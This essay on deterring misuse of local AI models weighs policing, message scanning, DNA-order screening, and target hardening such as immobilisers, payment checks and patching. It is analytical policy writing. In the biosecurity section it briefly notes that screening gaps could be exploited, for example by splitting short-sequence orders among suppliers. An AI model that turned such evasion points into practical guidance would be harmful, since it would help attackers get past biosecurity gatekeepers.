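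*Who Should We Fear More*, a modelling study, explains why the number of practical steps in an attack matters. Suppose that ten strong actors, such as states, each have a 90 per cent chance of completing any given step, and that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance. If an attack takes ten steps, three or four strong actors should succeed, and almost certainly no weak ones will. If it takes two steps, about eight strong actors and 100 weak ones should succeed. Tools that remove steps therefore shift the danger towards weak actors, whom governments find hardest to watch.

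For now, capable groups probably pose more danger than loners. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes two biosecurity specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. Groups are in some respects easier to deter than loners because they have leaders, property and plans for the future.

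### Terrorists and the risk of capture

Some terrorists do change their plans when they expect to fail. Iyman Faris, an American working for al-Qaeda, looked into cutting the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge, but in 2003 he sent word that "the weather is too hot", meaning security was too tight. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors, introduced in airports in 1973, sharply reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased, so some terrorists had switched to easier targets.

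In both cases the attackers feared being stopped, which is different from fearing prison. Identifying an attacker afterwards does little to make an attack fail, and local models make it harder for police to discover the plan beforehand.

Fear of capture can lead a group to attack earlier, because it has no reason to wait if it expects to lose everything soon. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway two days before a planned police raid on its premises, apparently to disrupt the investigation.

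### Steps that still need a supplier

Someone planning a biological attack can download a model but still has to obtain the pathogen, and one way is to make it from DNA ordered from a company. In 2017 scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, so they act as gatekeepers, like payment firms and model hosts.

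Until recently, American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders only if they chose to. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers' identities and look for dangerous sequences. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but points out that it doesn't cover sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, so an attacker could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that it doesn't apply to machines already in laboratories.

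The policy also leaves out anyone without federal funding, which probably includes most people who would misuse a local model. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with existing text. Suppliers may also find it simpler to screen all their customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers too, because they want access to the American market.

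In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would use one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers uncertain about which ones screen.

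In the formula for mass harm, a 72 per cent failure rate has the same effect as deterring 72 per cent of attackers, and it also applies to people who don't fear prison. But 72 per cent is still far below 99.9 per cent. Gronvall therefore calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would reduce deaths from a natural pandemic as well as from an attack that isn't prevented.

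## The price of catching more offenders

To make a $700 fraud not worth the risk even for somebody who dreads prison, police in England and Wales would have to bring roughly 158,000 fraud charges a year instead of 5,530. If all those fraudsters served the 3.2 months that the threshold assumes, they would fill about 42,000 prison places at any one time, nearly half the current prison population. If the threat worked, offending and the bill would both fall. But the state would have to build much of that capacity first for the threat to be credible.

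Other ways of catching people need less money, but some of them expose everybody's messages to inspection.

### Detectives and forensic units

The best evidence on what extra detectives achieve comes from shootings. According to Cook, American police made an arrest in 46.5 per cent of fatal shootings in 2024 but only 31 per cent of non-fatal ones, even though survivors can often describe the attacker. Homicide detectives have lighter caseloads and get priority at the laboratories. In 2019 Denver set up a unit to investigate non-fatal shootings as thoroughly as murders, and the arrest rate rose in its first year. Nobody has yet established whether shootings fell.

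Chicago's experience is closer to AI misuse because it concerns digital evidence. In 2019 its police opened three centres where trained officers extract and edit video and process data from phones. Before that, detectives had tried to do this work themselves, without enough training, equipment or time. The share of homicides that led to an arrest and a prosecution rose from 18 per cent in 2018 to 25 per cent in 2020, while rates in other cities fell. Cook, who led the evaluation, says he can't prove the centres caused the rise. He also warns that researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that DNA tests, databases and similar tools make detectives more productive.

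Even if the centres caused the whole increase, they raised the chance of a prosecution by only about two-fifths. The same improvement would lift the English charge rate for fraud from 0.13 to 0.18 per cent, which would not change a fraudster's decision. For intimate images it would lift the rate from 0.4–2 per cent to 0.6–2.8 per cent, and a teenager's threshold for being deterred is 2 per cent at most. Money for extra detectives would therefore be much better spent on image cases than on fraud.

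AI tools could save some of the detectives' time. In 2019 the Home Office described a program that searched a one-terabyte drive for known abuse images in 30 minutes, a job that had previously taken officers up to a day. It recognises only pictures already on a police list, so it would miss anything the suspect had made with a local model. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) also repeats a warning from NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, that officers may spend effort on an AI-generated child while a real one needs help.

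### Victims, undercover officers and platform records

Many cases fail because the victim stops cooperating. In Indianapolis, police staff who play no part in the investigation contact gunshot victims and offer help, and a study cited by Cook suggests that more victims then cooperate. A similar service for victims of fraud and sexual image abuse would be cheap. An online form that captures the account name and the picture before they disappear would also help, if someone has time to read the reports.

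Undercover work is effective where offenders trade with each other. In South Korea's latest crackdown on online sex crime, undercover investigations averaged about one arrest each. Each operation requires officers to pose as someone else for weeks or months, and courts may throw out the case if the officer suggested the crime. Undercover work also misses offenders who neither buy nor sell.

Police can't do much with an account name until the platform tells them who uses it. Since August 2026, EU rules have let a prosecutor in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another, which must answer within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Requests through foreign authorities often took months. Prosecutors can demand the identity of an account holder for any offence, but they can generally demand the account's messages only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at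 least three years.

Britain's similar agreement with the United States covers only offences with a maximum sentence of three years or more. Parliament made creating a fake nude of an adult a magistrates' court offence with a much lower maximum, so police can't use the fast route to data for it. Raising the maximum to three years would probably deter few teenagers, but it would give investigators access to the data. That access is perhaps the best argument in this field for a longer sentence, and it doesn't depend on severity deterring anyone.

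A government could instead require people to prove who they are before they open an account. South Korea imposed this rule on its large websites in 2007. In 2011 intruders stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. It found no significant fall in illegal posts, and some users had moved to foreign sites.

### The European fight over scanning

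Companies can also look for offenders in people's private messages. EU law protects the confidentiality of communications, but a temporary exemption introduced in 2021 allowed webmail and messaging services to scan for child abuse material voluntarily. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the French social app Yubo reported doing so in 2023 and 2024. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the member states couldn't agree to extend it. A new one took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the new exemption excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

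The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022. The European Commission's original proposal included scanning messages on users' devices before they were encrypted. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament and eventually the member states rejected this. Parliament now wants services to search only specific users, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. At least nine governments want to let services search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

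The encryption question may have reopened. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies scan messages on users' devices after all. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, but they still disagree on the main points.

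### False alarms when offenders are rare

Suppose a government scans 100 million devices, and one in 10,000 belongs to an offender. The scanner flags 99 per cent of offenders' devices and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else's. It finds 9,900 of the 10,000 offenders but also flags 99,990 innocent people, because innocent people far outnumber offenders. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged devices belong to offenders.

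A more sensitive scanner would hardly help. Even if it caught every offender, the share of flagged people who are offenders would still be 9 per cent. That share depends mostly on how common offenders are among the people scanned.

| Offenders among 100 million devices | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged devices that belong to offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 99,990 | 9% |
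| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 99,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 990,000 | 99,000 | 91% |

If judges instead approved scans of 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, the same scanner would flag 4,950 offenders and about five innocent people. These numbers support Parliament's position regardless of one's views on privacy.

If a forensic examiner needed two days to check each flagged device in the first example, the work would occupy 1,000 examiners for a year, and more than 900 of them would spend it checking innocent people's devices. Offenders could also avoid the scan by using an old computer or removing the software. If half of them did, the share of correct flags would fall below 5 per cent.

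Scanners check individual files, and a device holds many of them. Thorn, an American non-profit that supplies detection software, says its classifier for abuse images can run at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, somebody with 1,000 innocent photographs would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Thorn also says 99 per cent of the images flagged at this setting are correct. Both figures can be true only if at least one in eleven of the test images was abuse material. Microsoft identified about 26,000 such items among the 9.6 billion it processed in 2024, or one in 370,000. It will have missed some, but the true proportion is surely far below one in eleven.

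Scientists' criticism of scanning is weaker for known images. PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, compares a picture's digital fingerprint with a list, and its estimated error rate is at most one in 50 billion. Across 1,000 photographs on each of 100 million devices, it would produce at most about two false matches. Companies' results are worse but still good. Google's staff rejected ten of the 1,834 items that its matching system flagged in 2024. Yubo, an app popular with teenagers, looks for new images and grooming, and reported that its moderators took no action on 13 per cent of flagged cases. That is far better than the 91 per cent in the example, probably because adults seeking children are much more common on Yubo than in the general population.

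But an image newly generated by a local model isn't on any list, so the accurate method can't find it, and the method that might find it makes many mistakes.

A correct match can also point to the wrong person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into people who had done nothing wrong, because intruders had hijacked their social media accounts to post abuse material, according to Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*. The scanners had worked properly, but a prosecutor still had to read each case before dropping it, an average of about 177 cases for each of the unit's 13 prosecutors assigned to this work.

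### Privacy and the case for scanning

Scanning would still be open to objection if scanners never made mistakes. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), which restored voluntary scanning, acknowledges that such scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. He wants a concrete suspicion, a judge's order and protection for lawyers' conversations with their clients. According to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning in December 2026. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns on the issue. An earlier letter, summarised in TU Darmstadt's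 *Chat Control*, argued that offenders could easily get around the scanners and that scanning on devices undermines encryption.

Supporters of scanning reply that lists of known images exist only because somebody found each image when it was new. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-rights groups, adds that a law limited to suspects would achieve little because judges can already authorise searches of them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* points out that critics predicted a very large number of false alarms from PhotoDNA, which never happened. That is a good answer for known images, but it doesn't settle the question for classifiers, which work differently.

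The strongest evidence that supporters of scanning have is the drop in reports when it stopped. Abuse reports concerning the EU fell by about 58 per cent when a similar legal gap opened in December 2020, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself almost certainly didn't fall, so police lost leads. Nobody can say how many offenders escaped as a result, because member states' conviction figures are too patchy. The European Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it wasn't.

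The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) proposes a compromise called upload prevention. Before encrypting a picture, the user's device compares it with the list of known images and blocks it if it matches. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* compares this to a malware check. A false match would then lead to a failed upload instead of a police visit, which removes much of the problem with false alarms. Critics would still object that a government could add other pictures to the list. The IWF answers that the law and independent oversight forbid this, but that protection depends on the government continuing to obey both.

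To find people who make images at home and never send them, a government would have to scan the files on everyone's computers, and no EU institution is proposing that.

### China's warnings to likely victims

China looks for fraud on a scale that few democracies would accept. 张 reports that police described a system at a July 2026 briefing that detects AI-enabled fraud from call patterns. It looks for frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that record the voice of whoever answers, repeated collection of face images, and video requests from abroad. It warns local police, who try to talk the target out of paying. People can also upload a suspicious video, recording or picture to the national anti-fraud app, which checks it for signs of AI.

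The call patterns are useful against local models because fraudsters still have to reach their victims, whichever model they run and wherever they run it. The app also avoids most of the problem with rare offences, because people upload only what already looks suspicious. If a tenth of uploads were fake and the detector were as good as the imaginary scanner, about 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. But real detectors miss many fakes, and people the app wrongly reassures may be more likely to pay.

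In the first half of 2026 the police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services and took action against providers more than 30 times, with measures from warnings to closure. These figures don't measure how many frauds the warnings stopped, how many innocent callers the system flagged, or whether fraud fell. If each action followed a separate inspection, about one in 20 inspections led to action, but nobody outside the ministry knows how the police chose whom to inspect.

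The loss of privacy is easier to see. Police can also use an anti-fraud system to monitor other behavior. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that police had used the anti-fraud app to identify and question people who had looked at foreign financial news sites.

### Making targets harder to harm

The same money could instead fund measures that make misuse fail. Car theft is the best-measured example. From 1998 the EU required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that this cut car theft in the Netherlands by roughly 40 per cent between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Preventing each theft cost about €1,500, roughly the cost of keeping one person in an English prison for nine days.

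The United States did not require engine immobilizers, and most Hyundai and Kia cars from the 2010s lacked them. Around 2021, videos on social media showed how to start these cars with a screwdriver and a USB plug, and thefts rose many times over. This was a small-scale example of a fully diffused capability, since anyone could learn the method and nobody could withdraw it. Both companies then released a free software update. In 2024 insurance data, cars with the update had about half as many theft claims as similar cars without it. Some thieves broke in anyway and gave up only when the engine wouldn't start, so owners still paid for broken windows.

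Banks can do something similar with payments. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the receiving account, and since October 2024 they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days. They must also refund most customers whom a fraudster has tricked into paying, which gives them a reason to check payments more carefully. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 186,000 such frauds in 2024, a fifth fewer than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2 per cent, so fraudsters seem to have taken more per fraud. The evidence for the checks is mixed, and the newest rules applied for only the last few months of 2024.

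Fraudulent payments are even rarer than offenders in the scanning example. British customers made about five billion instant transfers in 2024, and the banks counted one fraud for every 27,000 of them. A check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would stop five million honest payments. Banks can accept this because the customer only has to deal with a phone call or a day's wait, whereas someone wrongly flagged by a police scanner can lose their computer, job and reputation.

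Updating software can do far more than punishment to prevent intrusion. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017, two months before the attack. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 English hospital trusts, and the government later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Every infected organisation was running an unsupported version of Windows or had not installed the fix. American prosecutors eventually charged a North Korean programmer, who has never stood trial.

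Patching can be difficult in places like hospitals, which own scanners that run only on old software and can't easily be switched off for an update. Attackers can also study a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes. But defenders have coped before with powerful tools that attackers also have. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which lack the staff to use such tools.

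### Where to spend the next detective

Spending on protecting computers from intrusion clearly does more good than spending on punishing intruders. Police bring roughly one charge for every 11,000 offences, while fixing a security flaw works equally well against a teenager next door and an army officer abroad. Protection is also the better use of money against mass harm, because vaccines and checks on DNA orders still work when the attacker doesn't care about prison. Fraud calls for both protection and punishment. Payment checks reduce what a fraudster can take, and police can concentrate on the accounts that receive the money.

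A person's likeness can't be protected in the same way. Researchers have developed tools that add faint noise to a photograph to disrupt image generators, but the tools protect only pictures treated before sharing, and the noise may not work on newer models. Few people could remove every photograph of themselves from the internet, and a classmate can always take another. Victims can send digital fingerprints of an image to a service called StopNCII, and participating platforms then block copies. This limits the spread of an image the victim knows about but doesn't stop anyone from making one.

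Image abuse is therefore the misuse that its targets are least able to defend against. It is also the one where police have the best chance of finding the offender with few resources, because the victim often knows who had the photograph. A detective moved from foreign ransomware gangs to fake nudes in local schools would probably bring many more charges a year, against people much more likely to be frightened by them.
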